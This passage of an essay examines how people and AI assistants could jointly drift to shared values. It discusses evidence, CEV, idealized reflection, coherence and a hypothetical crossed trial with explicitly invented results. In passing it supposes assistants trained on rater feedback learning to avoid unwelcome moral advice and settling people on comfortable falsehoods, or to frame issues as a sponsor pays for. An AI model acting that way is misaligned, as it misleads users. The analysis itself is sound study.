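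The closest thing to field evidence is the same paper's analysis of WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. If models learn from their users and then narrow what those users think about, variety should fall faster each time a newly trained version replaces an old one.

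On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, but over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis of the most active 1% of users that controlled for who they were, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes. Only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

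Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure counts the subjects people raise rather than their views on them, so a thousand users who discussed only abortion, and disagreed about it completely, would look uniform. The researchers also didn't know whether the new versions had learned anything from recent users' moral views. The drops would be expected if the loop were operating, but a change in how people used each version could also have caused them.

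### What it would take to observe a joint equilibrium

No study has observed a society-wide joint equilibrium. The experiments above establish several of the separate steps, mostly over hours or weeks. The only analysis that covers a large population for a year does not measure the values of either the people or the models.

To show that people and AI assistants had reached an equilibrium in their values, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions about their values for years, and ask every new version of the assistants those people use. The two sets of answers would have to converge and then stop changing. Agreement alone would not be enough, because models learn from human writing and would share many of their users' values even if neither influenced the other. The sample would need to represent the whole society, including people who rarely use AI, since their answers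 would show whether everyone's values were changing for some other reason.

Researchers would then have to check that neither people nor AI systems were still changing the other's values. They could randomly assign some people to talk with an assistant more often and see whether their values changed any further. A company could train two copies of a model, one on recent feedback and one on feedback from before assistants became popular, and compare their moral advice. If the copy trained on recent feedback gave the same advice as the model already in use, people would no longer be changing the model's values. If its advice also differed from the other copy's, that would suggest the feedback had changed between the two periods.

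Transcripts can't replace these tests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for identifying "value judgment distortion" in real conversations, such as when an assistant gives a confident moral verdict instead of helping the user clarify her own values. Reviewers can find such exchanges in a log, but they can't learn from it what the user believed a year later. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests that AI companies are best placed to run randomized studies on their own users, and that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers. The extension would measure the effect on people, but to measure the effect on models, outsiders would still need the companies to disclose which feedback had trained which version.

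## Comparing the outcome with reflection without AI

If those tests showed that people and their assistants had reached a joint equilibrium, researchers still wouldn't know whether it was a good one. The worry is that the new values might be far from where unassisted reflection would lead. But it is hard to determine where that is, or to measure how far the new values are from it.

Comparing the outcome with reflection without AI is attractive because nobody has to say in advance which values are right. The islanders and the valley people could agree that which example an assistant mentions first shouldn't decide their dispute about companions. They could then ask whether people would have reached the same view without assistants. A drug trial makes a similar comparison between patients who take a drug and patients who don't, but it also has a measure of health. Without such a measure for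 values, researchers could learn that assistants had changed people's values and still have no way to tell whether the change was good.

### Problems with a single baseline

Nobody can observe what the islanders would have thought if they had never had assistants. Some volunteers could give up their assistants for a year, but they would still talk to neighbours whose views assistants had influenced. Surveys from before the assistants arrived record only people's starting views, which would have changed over ten years anyway. The useful comparison is with a world that has AI companions but where no AI takes part in people's thinking about them. Without any AI, there would be no companions, and nobody would wonder whether one may profess love.

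Simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest that reflection without AI also has several possible end points. The island and the valley reached opposite views before anyone there consulted an assistant. If assistants later moved the islanders to the valley's view, the islanders would be far from the view they had reached by themselves, but they would hold the same view that the valley people had reached without AI.

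The comparison also depends on how good unassisted thinking is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists moral changes that owed a lot to pressure. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president had a revelation that the Church should end it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing a war. The essay also suggests that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won.

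Such origins show that people who think without AI don't always change their minds for good reasons, though the resulting values can still be right. Abolition was an improvement whoever pushed for it. An islander may have learned her views about duty to parents from a government textbook, or from a popular film about a lonely grandfather. If assistants moved people away from views they got from propaganda, it could be good that those people ended up with different values than they would have reached without AI.

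### Coherent extrapolated volition

One response is to compare the outcome with what people would think under better conditions than they have actually had. Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

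Yudkowsky illustrates this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Fred has also decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants on reflection. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people develop their values in company, and someone reasoning alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to those values.

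Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to describe such an extrapolation. Spread is high when a person's later view is hard to predict or partly random. The widower's daughter would have a high spread if she might end up for or against affectionate companions depending on which novel she read. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would be angry if the companion deceived her father and just as angry if the family took it away. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain her later view to her now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the view incomprehensible. Forethought's essay gives the example of how hard it would be to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

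Distance in this sense is different from how much someone's position changes, which is all a survey would measure. The daughter could move from strong opposition to strong support after learning one fact, or change her mind slightly for reasons she couldn't have followed a year earlier.

A view's distance from what people now believe doesn't show that it is mistaken either. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects that something about a good future would horrify people today, and he leaves open whether the past should have a veto over the future. He does propose that an AI give views people can't yet understand more weight as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons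 nobody can understand now. He thinks this is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

He wants the AI to leave people's options open where their extrapolated wishes diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, similarly limits the AI to acting on wishes that most people would share after extrapolation. If the island and the valley still disagreed, the proposal might give no answer about the widower.

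The proposal would be an awkward baseline for judging the loop, because people would have to ask an AI to extrapolate what they would have thought without AI. If that AI had learned how people reason from a population that assistants had already influenced, its answer would not be independent of the loop. Yudkowsky saw a related danger, that people who kept asking their extrapolated selves for answers might someday have no other way to find them. For that reason, he didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning. He also denied that the result would have any moral authority, and said he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it.

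### Whether reflection would converge

Yudkowsky's proposal gives the most guidance if people's extrapolated wishes agree. Forethought gives reasons to doubt that they would. People agree about goods like health and wealth partly because these serve almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more precisely, someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences will agree less about what to do. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

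The essay pictures reflection as a walk that is at least partly random. In this picture, how far apart two people end up depends heavily on whether anything pulls their reflection toward one place, and how strongly. A simple calculation, which isn't in the essay, shows this. If two people start together and take independent random steps of length 1, the typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n), which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If good arguments also move each of them a tenth of the way toward a common point at every step, the typical distance levels off at about 3.2.

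Forethought accepts that reflection tends to bring people somewhat closer to agreement. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may really disagree about its social consequences, and advanced AI could help them correct factual mistakes and errors in reasoning. But Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral facts, many questions remain that neither facts nor logic can settle. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and wanted the greatest total happiness, would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. People may also reflect differently, with some giving more weight to their intuitions and others to simplicity, and AI advisers with different training could push them further apart.

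A commenter in *CEV*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that agreement gets harder the further anyone extrapolates. The commenter would rather find what people agree on first and then extrapolate from that. This might produce more agreement, but it would also make the result depend on the order of the steps.

The argument against convergence is strongest for Forethought's question of whether people would agree on something close to the best possible future. The essay assumes this is a very narrow target. A rule about what companions may say needs much less agreement, and two families could accept the same rule while disagreeing about what happiness is. Still, given the argument, unassisted reflection is unlikely to have a single end point for every moral question.

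### Choosing an idealized self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) raises a deeper problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. To use this view, someone has to decide what counts as idealizing her.

One problem with giving her all the relevant information, which seems a natural choice, is that a being that could hold so much might be nothing like her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. To explain the appeal, this being can only say that it's a bit like happiness and mention abstract jazz. Carlsmith can't tell whether his galaxy-sized self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

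Learning can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. Carlsmith describes a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, while one who has read it will think she has learned something. An assistant that persuaded people without lying would raise the same difficulty.

A person could choose the idealized process of reflection she now prefers, but she may be undecided about that too, and some people would prefer a process that shut out unwelcome evidence early. Asking whether she would approve of the process afterward is circular, because the process itself can produce the approval, as brainwashing can. Someone who had reached a joint equilibrium with an AI would readily approve of how they got there, even if the resulting values were mistaken.

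Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an idealized self and must at some point choose what to value. He sees hypothetical selves as advisers whom a person may follow or ignore. They can still be useful when they disagree. Some of his possible selves might develop quite different values, but probably none would devote its life to eating bricks, and he thinks that is enough to make doing so a mistake for him. This suggests a more modest use of unassisted reflection, to identify conclusions that people would probably not have reached by any reasonable route.

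### A range instead of a point

Suppose four towns without AI assistants spend ten years thinking about companions. They have a free press, good information about loneliness, and contact with people who disagree with them. On the earlier scale, from −1 (a companion may never profess love) to 1 (it may do so whenever this gives comfort), the towns end at 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.5, so the gap between the lowest and highest is 0.3. A fifth town, similar to the others except that everyone uses AI assistants, reaches a joint equilibrium.

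If the fifth town ends at 0.55, it is only 0.05 above the other towns' range, or a sixth of that range's width. Comparing it with their average of about 0.36 would make the difference look more significant, because the fifth town is 0.19 from that average. But the town at 0.2, which never used an assistant, is 0.16 from the average. If the fifth town ends at 0.9, it is 0.4 above the range, which is more than the range's width.

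Even without assistants, the fifth town would have had a one in five chance of ending highest, because the five towns are similar. If the end points of such towns follow a bell curve, the other four results imply that a town without assistants would end at 0.55 or above about 15% of the time, and at 0.9 or above about 2% of the time. These figures are rough because they rest on only four towns and an assumed bell curve.

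They also depend on which towns researchers include. Suppose a fifth unassisted town had a government that jailed anyone who defended companions, and it ended at −0.8. Adding it would widen the range to 1.3, and an outcome of 0.9 would be above the top by less than a third of the range. Researchers would want to leave this town out, but deciding which towns reflected well enough to count is a smaller version of Carlsmith's problem. The range could also be too narrow. If all four original towns read the same newspaper, they probably ended closer together than independent towns would have.

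An outcome inside the range can still be a case of joint drift. Assistants could move a town from 0.2 to 0.5 by repetition alone, and the town would end up where another town had arrived without assistants.

A town could also give an ordinary answer to each question and combine the answers badly. The islanders allow affectionate companions, while the valley people forbid the affection and instead give workers paid leave to visit their parents. A town that forbade the affection and refused the leave would match the valley people on the first question and the islanders on the second, but the widower would have neither the companion's affection nor more visits from his children. Researchers would have to compare whole sets of values as well as separate answers.

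### Why a distant outcome is only a warning

An outcome of 0.9 is a reason to investigate how the fifth town reached it, but it doesn't prove that the town made a mistake. The other four towns could all have made the same mistake, and the assistants could have corrected it in the fifth.

Forethought explains how a mistake could be so widely shared. Many groups that suffered discrimination and cruelty won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. If that is a moral catastrophe, as Forethought suggests, many separate societies could reflect for a long time without noticing it.

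Something similar could happen in the towns. Suppose the four unassisted towns made their rules for people like the widower, who could understand the truth about their companions and might want to know it. They gave little thought to people with advanced dementia, who couldn't follow an explanation or come to a meeting to object. In the fifth town, assistants kept asking about these people. Residents visited care homes, saw that affectionate companions calmed many patients who were otherwise frightened, and relaxed the rule. The other towns had stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 because they all overlooked the same people.

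But the fifth town could also have reached 0.9 because the company that sells the companions trains the assistants to mention comfort first. The distance from the range would be 0.4 in either case.

The length of reflection matters too. A range built from the opinions of white Americans in 1800 might have excluded acceptance of interracial marriage, although many of their descendants came to accept it without help from AI. A new view may therefore lie outside the range only because assistants led people to it sooner.

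### If moral facts are independent of people

Whether all four towns could make the same moral mistake depends on what a moral mistake is. Moral realists, in the sense that matters here, believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. *The despair of normative realism bot* discusses a strong version of this view, in which moral facts exist in addition to the natural world that science describes.

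If realism is true, "mistaken" means false, and the alternative coherent systems objection applies in full, because coherence doesn't show which system is true. All five towns could be wrong, including those that never used an assistant. Unassisted reflection would then matter only as evidence, to the extent that it tends to lead people toward the truth.

That evidence could be poor. Forethought argues that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. A town that found the truth might therefore end up well outside the range. This doesn't make strange conclusions trustworthy in general, since presumably many more of them are false than true.

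Realism gives people more reason to expect agreement after reflection, but Forethought doubts that they would act on what they agreed on. If moral beliefs are motivating in themselves, people may avoid learning truths that would lead them to make sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. The feedback loop between people and AI could make this worse. If raters marked down moral advice they didn't want to hear, companies would train assistants to stop giving it, and people and AI could settle on a comfortable falsehood.

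### If moral facts depend on people's standpoint

Other philosophers, including those who hold the view Carlsmith examines, think that moral truths are built from people's own standpoint. On this view, a person can still be mistaken, because her present values may differ from those her own standpoint would support after suitable reflection. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. The widower may be in the same position. If he would stop valuing his companion's affection once he knew that it didn't love him, he is mistaken by his own standards, whatever the islanders think about harmless deception.

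The objection is weaker on this view because two incompatible systems can both be right for the people who hold them. The islanders and the valley people might each have reached values that their own standpoint supports. But the range of unassisted outcomes matters more than it did under realism. If the towns reflected in the right way, their end points determine which values are right for them, rather than just providing evidence about an independent truth.

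It is hard to decide which standpoint to judge from when the loop has changed the person's standpoint. In the earlier model, a daughter who began at 0 and learned nothing from her circumstances could end at 0.75 under her assistant's influence. From her old standpoint she might consider this a mistake, even though she endorses it from her new one. If only her present standpoint matters, the loop has changed both her values and the standard for judging them. A version of the objection therefore remains, because agreement with her present standpoint can't show that the loop improved that standpoint.

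### If there are no moral facts

Some philosophers think there are no moral facts. On this view, no town, including the fifth, can be wrong about morality. More than one set of values can still be coherent, but no set is the correct one.

People can still make mistakes about how to get what they want. If the fifth town allowed affectionate companions in order to reduce loneliness, and they made loneliness worse, its rule would fail by the town's own aims. People can also care about how their values change. Suppose the daughter discovers that she came to accept her father's companion mainly because her assistant always mentioned comfort first. She may dislike this enough to reconsider her view, or to campaign for assistants that present the issue differently. Her brother may learn the same thing about himself and not mind. If there are no moral facts, neither is making a moral mistake, but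 the daughter still has a reason to want protection from the loop, and a community of people like her could decide to provide it.

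## Requiring support from outside the loop

To protect itself from the loop, a community would need to check its values against something the loop didn't produce. Philosophers were looking for outside input of this kind long before AI, because a set of claims can be coherent without being true, as in a novel. Four conditions from their work can apply to values that people have worked out with AI systems. The values should start from credible judgments, the theories behind them should have support of their own, the values should survive consequences that the loop doesn't control, and people should be able to reach them by independent routes.

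### Credible starting points

In *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, Elgin (2005) argues that if something seems true to a person, she has a slight reason to think it is true. Elgin calls such beliefs initially tenable. People act on their beliefs, and when those actions succeed, the success is some evidence for the beliefs. People also learn what to ignore; for example, someone may stop trusting her premonitions after enough of them fail. Initial tenability is easy to lose. A finished system need not keep every initially tenable belief, but it must be as reasonable in light of them as any available alternative.

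In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun distinguish a judgment's initial credibility, which it had when reflection began, from its independent credibility, which it has apart from fitting the current system and can acquire at any time. Suppose an island nurse watches a patient discover that his companion never loved him, and she forms a new judgment because his reaction shocks her. Her judgment doesn't come from any principle, so it can count for or against one. If she accepts a judgment only because a principle implies it, that judgment can't support the principle. Baumberger and Brun require a system to include enough judgments with independent credibility, and they require people to be able to explain why they gave up earlier judgments.

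A society could apply this to the loop by recording people's judgments about care before assistants arrive, in a record nobody can revise. Years later, reviewers would ask why people had dropped each judgment they no longer held, and look for a reason that would have made sense to those who held it. They would also ask whether people would hold their newer judgments if they had never heard the principles that go with them. This would catch a society that has stopped caring about loneliness and can say only that its values fit together better without that concern. Knight quotes Elgin's warning that mutual support can come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations."

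One worry is that the condition protects old prejudices. In a racist society, people's racist beliefs count as initially tenable, and a record of their judgments would preserve those too. Elgin can reply that the presumption in favor of such beliefs is slight, and that a better system can explain why people were misled. Michael DePaul went further. He thought that a person could reasonably undergo a moral conversion, for instance after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and end up with beliefs that have little connection to her old ones. Knight agrees in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, because someone who merely tidies up her first judgments assumes that she already has as much of the moral truth as she ever will.

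But a weaker presumption gives people less protection from the loop. If they may drop any judgment once they have an explanation of how it misled them, they can get that explanation from an assistant in seconds. A strong presumption would make dropping judgments slower, but it would also have slowed abolition.

Elgin's reasons for treating beliefs as initially tenable also work better for ordinary beliefs than for moral ones. A woman who wrongly believes that the pharmacy is open will find the door locked, but an islander who wrongly believes that harmless deception is fine gets no such clear sign of the mistake. Brandt's challenge to the credibility of moral judgments therefore still stands.

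Both societies meet this condition. Each weakened one of the three judgments they started with and can give a reason. The islanders cite the nurse, and the valley people cite the unfaithful husband. The check will get harder to apply on the island as children grow up with companions. These children may never have thought it wrong to deceive people about love, so they will have no change of judgment to explain.

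### Background theories with support of their own

Someone can make a principle look well supported by using the same judgment twice. In Knight's example, a man is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and he adopts a principle of justice to that effect. He then offers a deeper argument for the principle, with the premises that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But he accepts the second premise only because of his original conviction, so the argument gives the principle no support that the conviction didn't already give it.

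Norman Daniels proposed his independence constraint to prevent this. To apply it, we set aside the judgments that support the principle and see whether anyone would still have reason to believe the background theory.

D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy the constraint with a trick, leaving some judgments out when they first choose their principles and bringing them in later to support a background theory. Knight replies that any judgment that bears on the principles belongs with them from the start, so people have none to hold back. DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgments isn't following the method. That is true of someone who cheats deliberately, but people can also count the same judgment twice without noticing.

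The constraint is also meant to detect principles that fit a person's judgments only by luck. DePaul suggested that the person could detect these by testing them on more cases, and the philosopher Margaret Holmgren favoured using both the constraint and further testing. In the loop, more cases help less, because the judgments about the new cases may come from the same assistant as the judgments about the old ones.

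An assistant can make double-counting hard to notice. Suppose the islanders defend harmless deception by pointing out that their assistant, which has learned from far more moral philosophy than any of them has read, also approves of it. But the company trained the assistant on islanders' ratings, and thousands of those ratings rewarded answers that excused harmless deception. When the islanders cite the assistant's approval as support, they are counting their own judgments twice.

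To check, the company could train a copy without any islander's ratings of answers about care or deception, then ask it the question again. If the copy still defended the islanders' principle and gave good reasons, those reasons would not come entirely from the ratings. But leaving out the islanders' judgments would be difficult. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss a similar proposal to remove the premises of certain arguments from an AI system's data, and they expect those premises to be scattered across large datasets in many forms. The islanders' tolerance of deception would likewise appear in their novels, newspapers and ratings of answers about quite different subjects.

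An assistant can be useful even if it isn't independent. DePaul described a conservative version of reflective equilibrium in which, once a person has settled on her starting judgments and how firmly she holds each one, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. An assistant that finds a contradiction in the islanders' views helps them, and they can check its reasoning. The assistant needs to be independent only if they count its agreement as a further reason to hold their views.

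Daniels's constraint also applies to rules that developers write. Brophy discusses systems in which a rule-based "governor" supervises a language model, and suggests treating its rules as background theories that people can revise. Under this constraint, the rules could serve as background theories only if they had some support apart from the judgments of the people they guide. The rules would soon lose that support if developers revised them whenever users disliked the results.

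Both societies can find background theories that pass this test. The valley people might cite research on whether old people with affectionate companions lose touch with their friends. The islanders might cite the view that a good life is one that feels good, which philosophers defended long before such companions existed. But many philosophers reject that view for reasons that are also independent of the islanders. Independence prevents double-counting but doesn't make a theory true, so each society could have honest support for its principle and still be wrong.

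### Consequences the loop does not control

Old people who skip meals to keep talking to their companions will lose weight, no matter how much the islanders approve of companions. Pain and illness are useful checks because they don't depend on what people and their assistants think of the practice that caused them. If people can live by a set of values only by being mistaken about such consequences, those values are flawed, even if they are coherent.

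In science, observation is supposed to settle disputes between coherent rivals. In *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2020) thinks BonJour struggled with the alternative coherent systems objection because he wanted coherence to settle what evidence should settle. Norton argues that evidence will, over the long run, distinguish between any two theories that make different claims about the world. If it never does, that is a reason to conclude that the theories weren't really different. This last inference doesn't carry over to ethics, where people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do.

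Consequences can be valuable even if they do less than this. Before companions arrived in a care home, the islanders could write down what they expected to happen to residents' weight, sleep, hospital admissions and visits from friends, and which results would change their minds. They could then assign companions to homes by lottery and have someone with no stake in the outcome collect the figures. Elgin points out that an observation can overturn a theory only if people have reason to trust the observation. A nurse's record of a resident's weight, for example, is easier to trust than a questionnaire that an assistant helped to write.

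This check would rule out values whose defence depends on false predictions. It would also challenge values that hurt people who are able to object. A society might teach that old people should bear pain without drugs, and its assistants might repeat this in every conversation, but some patients would still beg for morphine. If enough people suffered, they might revolt. A revolt expresses a judgment, which counts as outside input if its leaders formed it from their own suffering instead of taking it from an assistant. But whether people revolt also depends on their power. People with advanced dementia can't organize a revolt, so their silence is no evidence that a practice suits them.

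Some consequences only appear to come from outside the loop. In the version of Tomašev and colleagues' model where institutions follow people, care homes gradually adapt to whatever people value, so living by the new values becomes comfortable whatever they are. Weight loss is a better test than satisfaction with a care home's timetable, because the timetable may have changed to suit the values being tested.

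The most important objection is that values determine how people interpret consequences. Suppose the widower's daughter tells him the truth and he cries for a week. The islanders see harm caused by her honesty, while the valley people see the grief of a man whose family has finally treated him with respect. Even severe pain can look different to a fasting monk and his doctor. A government can describe a revolt as a crime or as foreign interference.

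People who have said in advance what would count against their values can't reinterpret the results as freely. Some interpretations are also open to only one of the societies. The valley people can say that distress is sometimes worth it, but the islanders' whole case rests on comfort, so they can't easily dismiss evidence that companions leave people frightened. Consequences are therefore better evidence of whether a society's practices serve its own aims than of which society has the better aims.

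### Agreement between independent witnesses

In a story Elgin tells, someone steals a Latin book from a schoolgirl named Meg's locker. The three possible witnesses are Anne, who is usually too busy proving theorems in her head to notice much, Ben, who often forgets his glasses, and Chauncy, who is a liar. Nobody would believe any of them alone. But all three report that the thief had spiked green hair, and they move in different circles and don't speak to one another. They probably wouldn't all make the same unlikely mistake, so the best explanation is that they saw a thief with green hair.

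Elgin thinks coherence justifies beliefs only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the beliefs are at least roughly true. The coherence of a good novel doesn't count, because the novelist's skill best explains it. The corresponding condition for values is that people reach the same view by routes that have little in common except the reasons for it. This would rule out agreement that a single assistant produced by repeating itself.

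Independent routes to the same conclusion can't make up for starting judgments that have no credibility of their own. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects and twenty witnesses, all of whom name Smith without having conferred. Suppose that no witness's testimony, taken alone, makes Smith's guilt more likely. Then each witness is just as likely to name Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and all twenty are just as likely to agree on him either way. The probability that he did it stays at 10%. Roche doesn't think this refutes coherentism. He argues that the fair test is whether coherence makes truth more likely when nobody knows how reliable the sources are, not when the sources have no credibility of their own.

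On a yes-or-no question, agreement can even count against an answer. Van Cleve discusses a formula from the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. It implies that two independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time are right 69% of the time when they agree. If each is right only 40% of the time, they are right only 31% of the time when they agree. If two cultures had inherited the same kind of blindness about animals, their agreement might make their shared view more likely to be wrong.

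Elgin also notes a way for witnesses to agree without conspiring. If the three students had described a thief who fitted a stereotype, Anne and Ben could each have filled in the description from what seemed plausible, and they would have agreed because the same expectations influenced them both. AI systems that have learned from the same text could agree for the same reason.

### A crossed trial

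Researchers could use a crossed trial, which includes every combination of the factors being compared, to test whether people's routes are independent. They would recruit valley people, who mostly start out against affectionate companions, and islanders, who mostly start out in favour. Then they would randomly assign people to discuss the question for several weeks with assistant X, with assistant Y, or only with other people. Half of each group would hear about the nurse first and the other half about the unfaithful husband first, making twelve combinations in all. Some months later, the researchers would ask everyone about new cases, so that nobody could repeat earlier answers.

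The results in the table are invented. They use the earlier scale for professions of love, which runs from −1 (never) to 1 (whenever this gives comfort). Each figure is the average across the two orders of cases.

| Help | Valley people, starting near −0.6 | Islanders, starting near 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Assistant Y | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| No AI | 0.42 | 0.58 |

If researchers had tested only assistant X, the results would have looked impressive, because two groups that started 1.2 apart finished 0.04 apart. The company that makes X might then announce that it had settled an old moral dispute, but the company that makes Y could make the same claim for a different answer.

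The four groups that used an assistant had an overall average of 0.52 for their final views. The average for each assistant is 0.20 away from this, and the average for each starting view is 0.02 away. Variance depends on the squares of these distances, 0.04 and 0.0004, so the choice of assistant, which the researchers made at random, accounts for 99% of the variance between the four averages, and the starting view accounts for 1%.

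That figure describes groups, and individuals would vary much more. If people typically differed from their group's average by 0.3, the assistant would account for about 31% of the variance between individuals. With 100 people behind each average, the difference of 0.40 between the assistants would still be hard to mistake for chance, because it would be about 13 times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone might move it. The difference of 0.04 between starting views would be only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

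The people who used no AI finished at 0.50 on average. Assistant X's users ended 0.18 below that and assistant Y's users 0.22 above it. The valley people and the islanders remained 0.16 apart without AI, but only 0.04 apart with either assistant. In this example, the assistants removed some disagreement that discussion among people had left in place, but moved their users in opposite directions. The 0.50 average isn't necessarily the right answer, but if there is only one right answer, at least one assistant led its users away from it, and those users could not have discovered this by talking to one another.

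The order of cases matters too. Baumberger and Brun report that Elgin accepts that reflection can end in different places depending on which conflicts a person deals with first, and that more than one way of proceeding can be acceptable. A small difference between people who heard about the nurse first and those who heard about the husband first would therefore not be a serious problem. But a difference of 0.4 would give people good reason to hear the cases again in the opposite order.

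A trial like this measures only how assistants influence people. To include the rest of the loop, the companies would have to give each group its own copy of an assistant and retrain that copy on the group's ratings, so that each group and its copy formed a small loop. Researchers would need several such groups for every combination, because one persuasive member could move a whole group and its assistant in a direction unrelated to X or Y.

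The two societies already resemble part of this trial, because they thought of different cases first and then reached different views without assistants. Independent agreement supports neither view. Both societies still believe that love matters in care, but they inherited that judgment from the same starting point, so their agreement about it isn't independent.

### When every group ends near the middle

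Now suppose instead that valley people and islanders in the trial all finish between 0.48 and 0.52, whether they use X or Y and whichever case comes first. The assistant then accounts for almost none of the variance, and people seem to have reached the same view by several routes.

But the trial compares groups, so it can't detect an influence that is the same in every group. The results would be identical whether 0.5 is the best-supported answer and the assistants helped everyone to find it, or the best-supported answer is 0.2 and both assistants move people up by 0.3.

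Shared training data could easily produce such a common influence. Two companies may train on much the same books and websites, hire raters from the same agencies and give them similar instructions. One company may train its model partly on the other's output. If most of that material treats a compromise as the reasonable answer to any moral dispute, both assistants will lean toward 0.5 regardless of the merits. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences between six companies' models. Shared training could explain this result, but so could all six models having learned to give people good reasons.

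Adding more assistants helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent sources that would be as informative as a group of sources with correlated errors. Six assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent assistants, and a thousand are equivalent to only about 1.25.

The group without AI provides some protection. If its members finished at 0.2 while everyone with an assistant finished at 0.5, researchers would know that the assistants had something in common. If its members also finished at 0.5, the case for 0.5 would be stronger but not conclusive, because they would have grown up with many of the books used to train the assistants, and assistants would have written some of what they had read recently.

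Researchers could also add an assistant with different training, perhaps only on text from before chat assistants existed, or on material from a culture with other ideas about parents and machines. If it also brought people to 0.5, a shared influence would be a less likely explanation. The new assistant would have its own faults. One trained only on old books, for example, would repeat old prejudices. But these faults don't matter much for this purpose, as long as X and Y don't share them.

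### Whether the cause depended on the right answer

A difference between X and Y shows that something besides the merits of the case influenced people, but not which people should doubt their new view. To work that out, they need to look at what caused the change. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she got this belief from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true by coincidence. But the pill would have had the same effect wherever baobabs came from, so she no longer has any reason to hold it.

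Arguments of this kind are called debunking arguments. To apply one to a change in values, people would ask whether the same cause would have produced the change even if the right answer were different. Suppose assistant Y mentions comfort first because the company that sells companions paid for this. The company would have paid whether or not comfort matters more than honesty, so users persuaded by the emphasis have been given something like the pill. Now suppose Y mentions a study which found that patients with dementia became calmer. If the patients had become more agitated, a fair study would have found this, and Y's users would have heard something different. A change caused by the study passes the test, at least on the question of what calms patients.

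People can easily apply the test to the wrong cause. An islander may have heard about the nurse only because an assistant's developers happened to be testing it on questions about dementia. That accident explains why the islander thought of the case, but not why she found it convincing. Similarly, a proof is no less valid because a mathematician came across it by chance. The crossed trial shows whether people who heard the cases in another order reached a different view. If they didn't, the accident probably made no difference.

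When a change fails the test, people don't automatically have a reason to return to their old values. The woman who learns about the pill should stop believing that baobabs are native to Australia, but she hasn't learned that they aren't. If the daughter's old view came from a film and her new one from a sponsored assistant, she should be less confident in both.

The strongest reply to debunking arguments is that they threaten unassisted values as well. Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with evolution. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people to have surviving children, whether or not those attitudes were correct. If that undermines every value that evolution influenced, people have nothing left to compare the assistants' influence with. They couldn't even fall back on having AI systems follow whatever moral theory is true, because the judgment that this would be good is also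 a product of evolution.

Dale and Saad think arguments against all values at once are arguably the least plausible kind. If accepting an argument would mean giving up a huge share of their beliefs, people may be right to reject the argument instead. Local arguments, against particular values, are easier to accept. Knight reports one from Peter Singer, who suggests that people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge, but not from diverting a trolley, because their ancestors could kill at close quarters and couldn't kill by pulling a switch. Singer thinks that difference has no moral importance.

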